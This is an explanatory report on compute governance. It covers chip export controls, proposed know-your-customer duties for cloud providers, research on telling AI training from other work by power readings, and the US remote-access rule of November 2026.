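# Compute governance through cloud and consumer hardware: how it could be done and who could enforce it

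## What is compute governance, and where can hardware be controlled?

Compute governance is the attempt to steer who can build and run powerful AI systems by controlling "compute", meaning the computing power those systems need and the chips that supply it. Governments already do some of this. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers remote access, which means using chips in another company's data centre over a network without possessing them. Researchers have proposed many further controls, including chips that report their location and chips that stop working when a licence expires.

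### Why advanced AI takes so many chips

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly as the model works through its training data, which takes a lot of arithmetic. Bigger models need more arithmetic for each piece of data, and developers tend to give them more data. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP.

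Training with more compute has fairly regularly produced better models. Researchers describe this pattern with "scaling laws", in which a model's error on its training task falls along a smooth curve as the model, the data and the compute grow. The model's skill at any particular practical task is much harder to predict. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. The computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up most of the difference by using more chips.

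These are mostly AI accelerators, chips built for AI calculations in data centres. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used accelerator in 2023 and 2024. It performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, where "16-bit" means that each number is stored as 16 binary digits. Real training runs fall well short of this peak because chips sit idle until data or results from other chips arrive. Assuming 40% of the peak, one H100 delivers about 396 trillion FLOP a second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, equivalent to about 32,500 H100s running for 90 days or one running for about 8,000 years.

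The 10²⁶ figure comes from US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to notify the government of training runs above that size. No publicly known model had reached it when Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, but the number remains a common reference point. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, which on the same assumptions is about 3,250 H100s for 90 days.

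US export controls use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which rates the chip rather than the training run. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For the H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. According to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, a chip's peak speed usually rises in proportion as the numbers get shorter, so multiplying by bit length makes chips comparable across number formats. An H100, for example, scores about the same at 8 bits as at 16. A cap on TPP limits the speed of each chip but not total FLOP, since a buyer can use more of the weaker chips or run them for longer.

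Running a finished model also takes compute, and across all users it takes more than training does. But Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy may need only a few dozen chips, and consumer graphics cards can run smaller models. Controls on compute are therefore most effective for large training runs and services with very many users, and much less effective for one person running a model that somebody else has trained and released.

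### What makes chips governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because they can be detected, withheld and counted, and because very few firms make them.

Large AI data centres can be detected because of their size. The 32,500 H100s of the reference run would draw about 41 megawatts, based on the power rating of Nvidia's eight-chip servers, before counting networking, storage and cooling. A site that large needs building permits and a large grid connection, and it will often show up in satellite images, but the images won't show what goes on inside. Most large data centres hold ordinary servers rather than AI accelerators, and even a confirmed AI data centre could be used for almost anything. An owner might also conceal a site underground or within another industrial facility, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer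 hidden this way.

Access to computing power can be withheld because a chip is a physical object with limited capacity, and whoever holds it can disconnect everybody else. Data and algorithms can't be withheld once they are public, because they are so easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. A trained model is more like an algorithm than a chip, because the developer cannot take it back from someone who steals the weights.

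Chips come in discrete units with published specifications, so an inspector who knows how many a company has can work out the largest training run it could manage in a given time. The talent of its researchers is much harder to quantify. Regulators may still count the wrong thing, however. Executive Order 14110 also required companies to report large clusters, but it set the threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, three times as many as the reference run needs over 90 days. A developer could therefore have used a cluster below this threshold to train a model that had to be reported. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also notes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that companies report about themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

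The fourth property, concentration, varies a lot along the supply chain. It is highest near the start, where one Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Manufacturing is nearly as concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricating almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the whole contract chipmaking market at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC.

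Chip design is less concentrated than people often assume. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors above 90%, but that market excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. With those chips included, Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute was a little over 60% at the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Huawei's share is small but growing. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at that date, mostly on its own chips. A safeguard that only Nvidia adopted would therefore miss much of Google's computing power.

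Ownership of the chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held a combined 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. But owners and users are often different companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the compute they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. These estimates all come from company disclosures and analysts' reports, and they leave out chips smuggled into China.

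The five largest owners hold 71% of the world's stock of AI chips, but the total is now so large that the remainder matters. Stanford HAI puts the stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents (a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by the H100's). The reference run would occupy about 0.2% of that for three months. Everyone outside the big five together holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, enough in principle for some 150 such runs at once, though the chips are spread among many owners who could not easily pool them. Still, a regulator who persuaded only the five largest owners to cooperate would leave out plenty of capacity for training runs of a size that no public model had reached in early 2024.

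### Where control can take hold

Anyone who wants to use an AI chip has to own or rent it, so a government can intervene at the sale or the rental. Engineers may add a third point of control inside the chip.

Control at the point of sale is the oldest approach. An export control is a law that forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how to certain countries or users without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Its October 2022 controls, revised a year later, barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the machines and software for making such chips.

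Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that after an exported chip is delivered, the seller's government can neither recall it nor control its use. A few chips may be harmless on their own, but a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. Someone can also divert a lawfully exported chip to a place or user that the exporter's authorisation did not cover. Ansari objects that export controls assume chips can be checked after sale but provide no way to do so.

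A rented chip stays with the provider. In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a company rents out computing power over a network and the customer decides what to run on it. Providers include the big general-purpose clouds and "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave, which specialise in renting out AI accelerators. Egan and Heim argue that rental is the more precise place to intervene. The provider can cut a customer off at any moment, and it already records chip-hours for billing, so the 70 million H100-hours of the reference run would be hard to overlook on one account. Egan and Heim propose know-your-customer (KYC) rules, borrowed from banking, that would require providers to identify their large customers and report the risky ones to the government.

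I find no reason to doubt the billing point, but it holds for one account at one provider.

A customer can split its work among several providers or move to one in another country, and no single provider would see the whole job. Rules on renting compute also don't cover companies that train on chips they own, as Google does, unless the law also treats a company's own data centres as a provider, which Egan and Heim suggest it might.

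Controls built into a chip would, in principle, follow it wherever it went. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip, its firmware or its casing that reports on or limits how the chip is used. Ansari lists 20 hardware-level mechanisms, defined broadly enough to include cloud billing records and power meters, and sorts them by whether they monitor use, verify a claim or enforce a rule. They range from deployable today to speculative. The H100, for example, already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them weak evidence against an owner who wants to cheat. He cites an estimate that a purpose-built meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to spread.

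### What the control is for

Proposals for compute governance serve at least three aims, and a tool that suits one of them may be useless for another.

The first US chip controls aimed to deny a rival state the means to build advanced AI, especially for its military. Denial does not require the rival's consent, and it succeeds to the extent that the rival has less compute as a result. It does not address danger at home, because an American company that trains a hazardous model on lawfully bought chips does not violate any export control.

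The reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 were meant to help oversee dangerous training runs, wherever they happen, and the EU's threshold has the same purpose. For this kind of oversight, a government mostly wants information about companies within its own jurisdiction, and cloud records and KYC checks can supply a good part of it. However, FLOP are only a rough proxy for danger. Sastry and colleagues concede that a narrow model trained with little compute, in biology for instance, could be hazardous yet fall far below any general threshold. They also report the objection that licences for large amounts of compute would shield big companies from competition.

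Verifying an agreement between states is the most demanding aim, because each side needs trustworthy evidence about the other's data centres. Customer records kept by American cloud companies would be unlikely to satisfy the Chinese government, and a chip function that an American company could secretly alter might be worse than nothing, even if it worked well for denial. Ansari compares the task to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of tampering without assuming they can prevent it. He also finds that the least mature mechanisms he reviewed are the ones a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant metering on the chip and cryptographic proof of what a training run involved.

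The aims can also conflict. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of American clouds partly because customers who rent remain visible and can be cut off, whereas a ban would push them towards Chinese chips or other countries' clouds. The opposing argument is that rented chips do the same work as owned ones, and a military can benefit from them until its access is cut off. The choice depends heavily on how much denying China computing power speeds up its own chip industry. Some of the critics whom Sastry and colleagues cite think the effect is considerable, while others reply that China was pursuing independence long before October 2022. If the critics are right, each year of denial makes a later agreement harder to verify, because more of the chips it had to cover would come from companies beyond the reach of the United States and its allies.

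## What could a cloud provider learn about its customers?

A cloud provider knows who pays for its chips, how many they rent and for how long, but usually not what the chips are computing. Researchers who want providers to help oversee AI therefore start from the billing records and try to infer what the chips are doing from outside signs such as power use.

### How a know-your-customer scheme would work

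Banks must establish who their customers are and who ultimately owns them, and must report suspicious activity to the government. Egan and Heim's scheme would give similar duties to companies that rent out computing power. Suppose a company wants to rent the 32,500 H100s of the reference run for 90 days.

The checks begin at a threshold measured in total FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, and revising it regularly. Only a handful of models would have reached it at the time. The reference run is larger than any of them, so the company would need to pass the checks before it got any chips. The provider would have plenty of warning, since orders this large normally go through its sales staff.

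Customers who start small and keep buying are harder to deal with, because nobody knows their total in advance. The provider would keep a running count of their chip-hours, with warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached it without having passed the checks.

To pass the provider's checks, the company would supply proof of incorporation, its registered address, a tax number and the names of its directors and senior managers. It would also identify its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control it or own at least 25% of it, and give their nationalities, home addresses and government ID numbers. The provider would compare all this with official registers, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and look into any plan to sublet it.

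The government could define high-risk profiles for providers to report. Egan and Heim's suggestions include customers on US sanctions or export-control lists, customers with strong ties to a country of concern, customers whose funding has no clear source, and customers who request much more compute than the leading models normally take. In 2023, that last criterion could have flagged the reference run even if the customer met none of the others.

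After approval, the provider would watch for purchases larger than the stated project needed and for usage that didn't fit it, such as signs of training from a customer that had said it would only run a finished model. It would keep records of what it had supplied or refused, and the government could order the provider to suspend a customer that broke the rules.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) place these checks within four broader roles for providers: securing AI systems against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers tell them, and enforcing rules by withholding compute. They consider record keeping highly feasible because providers already do most of it. Closing an account is also easy, but blocking a particular model is not, because the provider can't see which model is running. They think ordinary good security practice protects a developer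 against opportunistic thieves but almost certainly fails against state-backed hackers. Verification is the hardest role to assess because it depends on how much a provider can find out without opening the customer's files.

### What the provider can see

Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. The table summarises what they found.

| Information | Does the provider already have it? | What it helps to establish | Could a customer falsify it? |
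|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Yes, much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | The kind and amount of work | By changing how the work runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | At some providers | The kind and amount of work, in more detail | By changing how the work runs, probably at a cost in speed |
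| Code, data and model | No | What the customer is building | Does not arise, as providers normally can't inspect it |

A provider can learn the most from billing data, which let it estimate how much computation a customer has used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calculates this by multiplying a chip's peak speed by the share of that peak it achieves, the number of seconds in use and the number of chips. The reference run comes to about 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming the chips achieve 40% of their peak. The provider knows every term except that percentage, which it must assume unless it reads the chips' activity counters. If it cautiously assumed that the chips ran at peak speed, its estimate would be 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

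Even an exact total of a customer's compute use sets only an upper limit on the size of any one training run. The customer may have used the chips to train several small models or to run a chatbot. Egan and Heim estimate that trial runs and revisions can bring a developer's total to two to four times what the final training run takes. By that estimate, a customer billed for 10²⁶ FLOP may have used only a quarter to a half of that on the final run.

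A provider could learn what a customer is doing by inspecting the work directly, but the big cloud companies have built ways for customers to prevent this. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, describes how customers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google can encrypt their data and keep the keys. They can also use confidential computing, which runs the work inside an isolated part of the hardware that the provider's staff can't read. Under US law, Lu thinks the government could probably require providers to report objective figures such as processing power used or training time. But compelled access to encrypted customer data might be an unconstitutional search, and an order to build decryption tools would probably be compelled speech.

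The same hardware might eventually let a customer prove one fact about its work, such as that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues favour developing this capability, but in 2024 nobody had fully validated it in commercial use.

### Telling training from other work

A customer who uses 32,500 H100s to serve a popular chatbot gets the same bill as one who uses them to train a new model. A provider can use workload classification to try to distinguish the two by signs visible from outside the workload.

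The difference between training a model and running it has a physical basis. When a finished model answers a question, data pass through it in one direction, called the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The weights are then updated. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this update was the most recognisable part of training because it causes a brief, deep dip in power. Other signs are less reliable. Training supposedly needs higher-precision numbers than running a model does, but Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that developers have trained large models at 8 bits.

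Heim and colleagues cited a classifier that sorted AI jobs into ten model designs with 95% accuracy, but warned that a 5% error rate might be far too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Researchers had also run most of the jobs themselves and had no reason to disguise them. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had yet systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate disguise.

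Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test two months later in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. From 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, their classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. If the same rate applied to customers, a provider with 1,000 innocent ones would wrongly suspect about 30. A size threshold would reduce that number, because very few customers rent enough chips to need classifying.

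Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. To see how it handled unfamiliar disguises, they left one family out of the training data each time and tested the classifier on it. It caught an average of 95% of the disguised training when the evader had no inside knowledge. When the evader could study an earlier version of the classifier, detection fell to between 43% and 87%. Disguises that spread training over several chips were the easiest to catch, with at least 99.6% detected, apparently because traffic between chips gives the classifier more evidence. That is encouraging for detecting large training runs, but the largest machine in the study had eight chips.

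These results depend on the readings being genuine. A cloud customer normally can't forge them, because the provider controls the underlying system, but a provider that trains its own models or colludes with a customer could. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore put the sensor outside the chip, clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, the H100's successor. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

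They also tested four ways of disguising training, each against a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. If the reference run slowed by the same amount, it would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours, which would make the customer more conspicuous in the provider's billing records.

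*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of cheating. The method records the current that an H200 draws during permitted work and flags anything that looks different. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if that rate held for each of 3,250 chips, there would be about 370 false alarms an hour. An inspector would therefore have to combine signals from many chips before acting.

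The method also depends on a clean reference recording. If the recording omits some permitted work, the monitor may raise constant alarms, which reveals the mistake. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may later miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

None of these classifiers measures how much training took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation, so a regulator would still have to get the amount of training from the customer's bill.

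### One training run at ten providers

A bill shows only the compute a customer bought from one provider. If a customer splits the reference run evenly among ten providers, each supplies about 3,250 H100s for 90 days, or 7 million chip-hours and 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a tenth of a 10²⁶ threshold, too little to trigger even the 50% warning. An even split among three providers would also avoid that warning. A threshold of 10²⁵ would catch the ten-way split, but it would miss a twenty-way split and cover many more legitimate customers.

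Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record the speed of a customer's computing as well as the total. This helps when a customer moves from one provider to the next. Someone who rents all 32,500 chips for nine days at each of ten providers in turn leaves a small total at each, but every provider sees computing at the full rate of a reportable run. If the customer instead rents 3,250 chips from each of the ten providers at the same time, both the speed and the total look modest to each provider. The main obstacle to splitting a run this way is technical, because the chips must exchange data constantly and links between data centres are slower than links within one. In 2024 Heim and colleagues still assumed that large training runs needed chips in one place. Ansari adds that spreading a run across providers makes classification less accurate.

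Someone therefore has to add up the records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that providers report each customer's total FLOP to BIS or to accredited auditors twice a year, and says that providers would probably also need a shared information platform. But a 90-day run could begin and end between two reports, so the totals might only help investigators reconstruct a violation afterward. Stopping one in progress would require a running total that all the providers update.

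US antitrust law may restrict what competing cloud companies tell each other about customers. Egan and Heim see a hopeful precedent in cybersecurity, where US authorities have said that properly designed sharing of threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

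Matching names does not work if one customer uses several. A company can rent through shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide who is behind an order. It can also rent through a reseller, and the provider may then see only the reseller. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, recommend know-your-customer (KYC) checks to identify the end user, but when a reseller is involved, it must make the same checks and pass on the answers. Scher and Thiergart, who consider the stricter case of a treaty between hostile states, advise inspectors to assume that all of a cloud's apparently separate customers may be one actor.

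### What banks' experience suggests

Banks have faced the same problem for decades. US law requires them to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and customers responded by "structuring" their transactions, or splitting them up to stay below the limit. Congress later made structuring a crime in itself.

Egan and Heim write that regulators did not enforce the bank reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks followed them. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Egan and Heim conclude that a compute regulator should be willing to impose substantial penalties from the start. They would also consider paying whistleblowers, since a regulator with little technical expertise may struggle to tell whether a provider is doing the checks properly.

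This history shows that penalties make banks file reports, but Egan and Heim give no figure for how much money laundering those reports uncover. The bank evidence therefore can't support an estimate of how many evasive cloud customers KYC would catch. Shell companies are still a problem for the US Treasury's financial crime office, which had funding for 350 staff in the 2024 budget.

A cloud regulator has two advantages over a bank regulator. Very few organisations want enough compute for a frontier model, so officials could investigate each one, which no bank regulator could do with cash deposits. A training run is also much harder to divide than a deposit, because splitting it among data centres requires skilled engineers and usually slows the work. Both advantages weaken if the threshold is lowered to catch split runs, because there are more customers to investigate and the smaller shares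 needed to stay under it are easier to place in data centres.

### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Privacy is the most common objection. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, for the view that KYC in the cloud is incompatible with privacy regulation. It also questions whether providers could legally or profitably monitor the content of customers' work on the scale required.

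Heim and colleagues reply that a scheme for frontier AI would cover a small number of companies, and that laws such as the EU's data protection regulation mostly protect individuals. This answers much of the criticism of a 2024 US proposal for identity checks on all foreign cloud customers. It is less convincing for the companies' owners and directors, because they are individuals and the provider would hold their home addresses and ID numbers. Someone would have to protect those files and limit what each government could demand from them.

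Trade secrets are a more serious problem for developers. Anthropic rents much of its compute from Google, which trains competing models. Google can already see Anthropic's chip-hours, so KYC would reveal little more to it. But a shared register might expose the size and timing of a developer's training runs to other rivals. Private set intersection would reduce the exposure, but after a match somebody would still have to see both totals to add them up. A government office or an independent auditor would be safer for this than a competitor.

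Physical sensors carry a greater risk of leaks. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical emissions from chips to recover the structure and even the weights of neural networks. But their classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, so a slower sensor might still detect training and leak less, though they didn't test how much it would leak.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial crime compliance cost $40.7 billion in the US in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services and so has an interest in the subject. A compute scheme with a high threshold would probably cost much less, because it would check very few customers, while banks check enormous numbers of ordinary ones. Egan and Heim put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so a customer on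 that scale could easily afford the paperwork. They expect more customers to cross the threshold as training runs grow, unless the government raises it.

They make a similar argument about small providers, which mostly lack the chips for a frontier training run and would fall outside the scheme. Heim and colleagues also found that small providers, like large ones, often collect the technical data already. But in the ten-way split each provider needs only 3,250 H100s, and if every provider of that size were exempt, evasive customers would know which ones to use. Reporting its chip-hour totals would cost a small provider little, since it needs the count for its invoices. Investigating shell companies and running a classifier would cost much more, so a regulator could reserve those duties for large providers, or do the work itself once it had identified a customer from the combined totals.

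## What does the law require of firms that rent out AI chips?

Most of the customer checks described so far are proposals. As of 4 December 2026, US law does not appear to require cloud companies in general to find out who is renting large numbers of chips. However, a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the supply of chips to foreign data centres that rent to Chinese customers. Chip sellers must now ask foreign data centres about their customers, so many providers are indirectly subject to a KYC duty through their suppliers.

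### How renting became an export question

For years BIS treated renting as outside export law. In advice from 2009, it reasoned that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by the law firm WilmerHale in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

This mattered little until October 2022, when Chinese companies could no longer buy the best AI chips but could apparently still rent them elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. US agencies are investigating it for possible export violations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration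 moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

The US first tried to regulate the renting of AI chips through cybersecurity policy. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks would have covered even a foreigner renting one small server, whereas Egan and Heim wanted checks only on the very largest customers.

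The comment period closed in April 2024, and the department does not appear to have issued a final version. The proposal's reporting requirements for AI training were based on Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. The identity checks are based on an order President Trump signed in January 2021, which the revocation did not affect, so the department could probably still finish that half of the proposal.

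The next KYC duty came in January 2026, as a condition of sale. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to sell China a group of chips that includes Nvidia's H200. It limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to US customers. It also requires the Chinese buyer to have "rigorous" KYC procedures that keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that an independent American laboratory must test every shipment, and that exporters must give BIS lists of the intended remote users. BIS is less able to check this KYC duty than any other, because a Chinese cloud company would be screening its own customers on behalf of the US government.

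A more general bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It would extend BIS's powers to cover remote access. Its author, the New York Republican Michael Lawler, argued that physical export controls do not apply to such access. The Senate has not passed the bill. WilmerHale wrote on 18 November that it had still not become law, and The Korea Times reported that senators were considering other measures, including one on chip tracking. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its supporters must start again in the House.

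### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS issued an interim final rule without waiting for the Senate. Such a rule takes effect at once, and the agency may revise it after public comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual attribution as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about issuing the rule.

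The central provision is section 744.24, a new part of the export regulations. Anyone who ships advanced AI chips or servers to a foreign data centre, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the chips' individual ratings. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS can impose this on sellers outside America because US export law still applies to the chips after they leave the country, and a separate rule extends it to advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

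A seller who is aware that a prohibited use is highly probable counts as "knowing" of it, and can't avoid this by not asking. According to a note to the section quoted in National Law Review, the seller must obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must show whether people or companies from the covered countries own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

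If a Japanese neocloud ordered 2,000 H200s and planned to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the server maker would need a licence before shipping. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, about 15,800, so the Chinese company would get 15.8 million, which is over the 12 million limit. If the neocloud planned to rent out only 700, or 11.1 million TPP, the server maker would not need this licence, but it would still have to tell the neocloud that going over the limit later requires one (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). If the neocloud then rented another 100 chips to a second Chinese customer, the total would pass 12 million and the neocloud itself would need a licence. This applies even though the chips haven't moved, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer within Japan.

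A covered company can't avoid the limit by having somebody else rent the chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also applies when a customer from another country is training a model for a Chinese company or supplying one to it. To find this out, a data centre would have to ask its customers about their own customers, so Holland & Knight expect more checking.

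An operator also can't stay under the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings. BIS adds up the capacity in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single unit, even if the link between them is only digital. Many large clouds fit that description, since their selling point is that customers can use several sites as one.

BIS also announced a new reading of an older control. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this always covered chips in other countries if a Chinese company remotely used more than 50% of the data centre's computing. This test appears to have no minimum size. A data centre with 500 H100s, all rented to one Chinese company, is well under 12 million TPP but would fall under the older control. Tom's Hardware's *New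 US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that in early November Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Nvidia seems to have had the 50% line in mind.

Section 744.24 makes an exception that lets a data centre supply any amount of computing for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content on a shopping site or social network, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must do nothing else, and Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that the exception does not extend to systems with generative models in them. A provider that can't see its customers' code will find it hard to confirm that a system meets these conditions, and in practice may have to take the customer's word.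 Detecting training from outside wouldn't settle the question, because a recommender needs training too.

BIS now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the report's contents, which include the parties and their parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. The exemption covers only the country requirement, so an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia still needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

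Data centres that were already renting out "significant" computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date isn't enough. Comments close only four weeks before the deadline, so operators may have to obtain a licence before they know whether BIS will change the rule.

### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

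BIS does not convert the threshold into a number of chips. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so at most 757 of them stay under 12 million. National Law Review estimates that at most three of Nvidia's largest racks, the GB300 NVL72, fall within the limit. Each holds 72 of Nvidia's newer chips.

The table compares this with the reference run of 10²⁶ FLOP and with an allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for licensing AI chips worldwide. BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the rule and has now formally rescinded it. All figures assume that chips achieve 40% of their 16-bit peak.

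| | Aggregate TPP | H100s | FLOP in 90 days | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 threshold | 12 million | 757 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
| AI Diffusion Rule, yearly allowance per customer | 26.9 million | about 1,700 | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Reference run | 515 million | 32,500 | 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |

A Chinese company that rented 757 H100s continuously would need more than ten years to complete the reference run and almost 13 months to reach even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

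WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low" and expects it to affect more companies than the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance would have. The two are not fully comparable, because the old allowance applied to everything a customer imported in a year, while the new limit counts only what a data centre rents to covered companies. A data centre with 100,000 chips and no such customers needs no licence under section 744.24, though it must still produce its KYC records when it buys more chips.

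The complaint is stronger for clouds with many small Chinese customers, because the rule appears to add all their chips together. A hundred start-ups that each rent one server with eight H100s would use 800 chips and put the cloud over the limit, although none could train a leading model. Until recently, BIS had also focused on much larger sites. In May 2025 it advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, and 758 H100s draw only about one megawatt before cooling.

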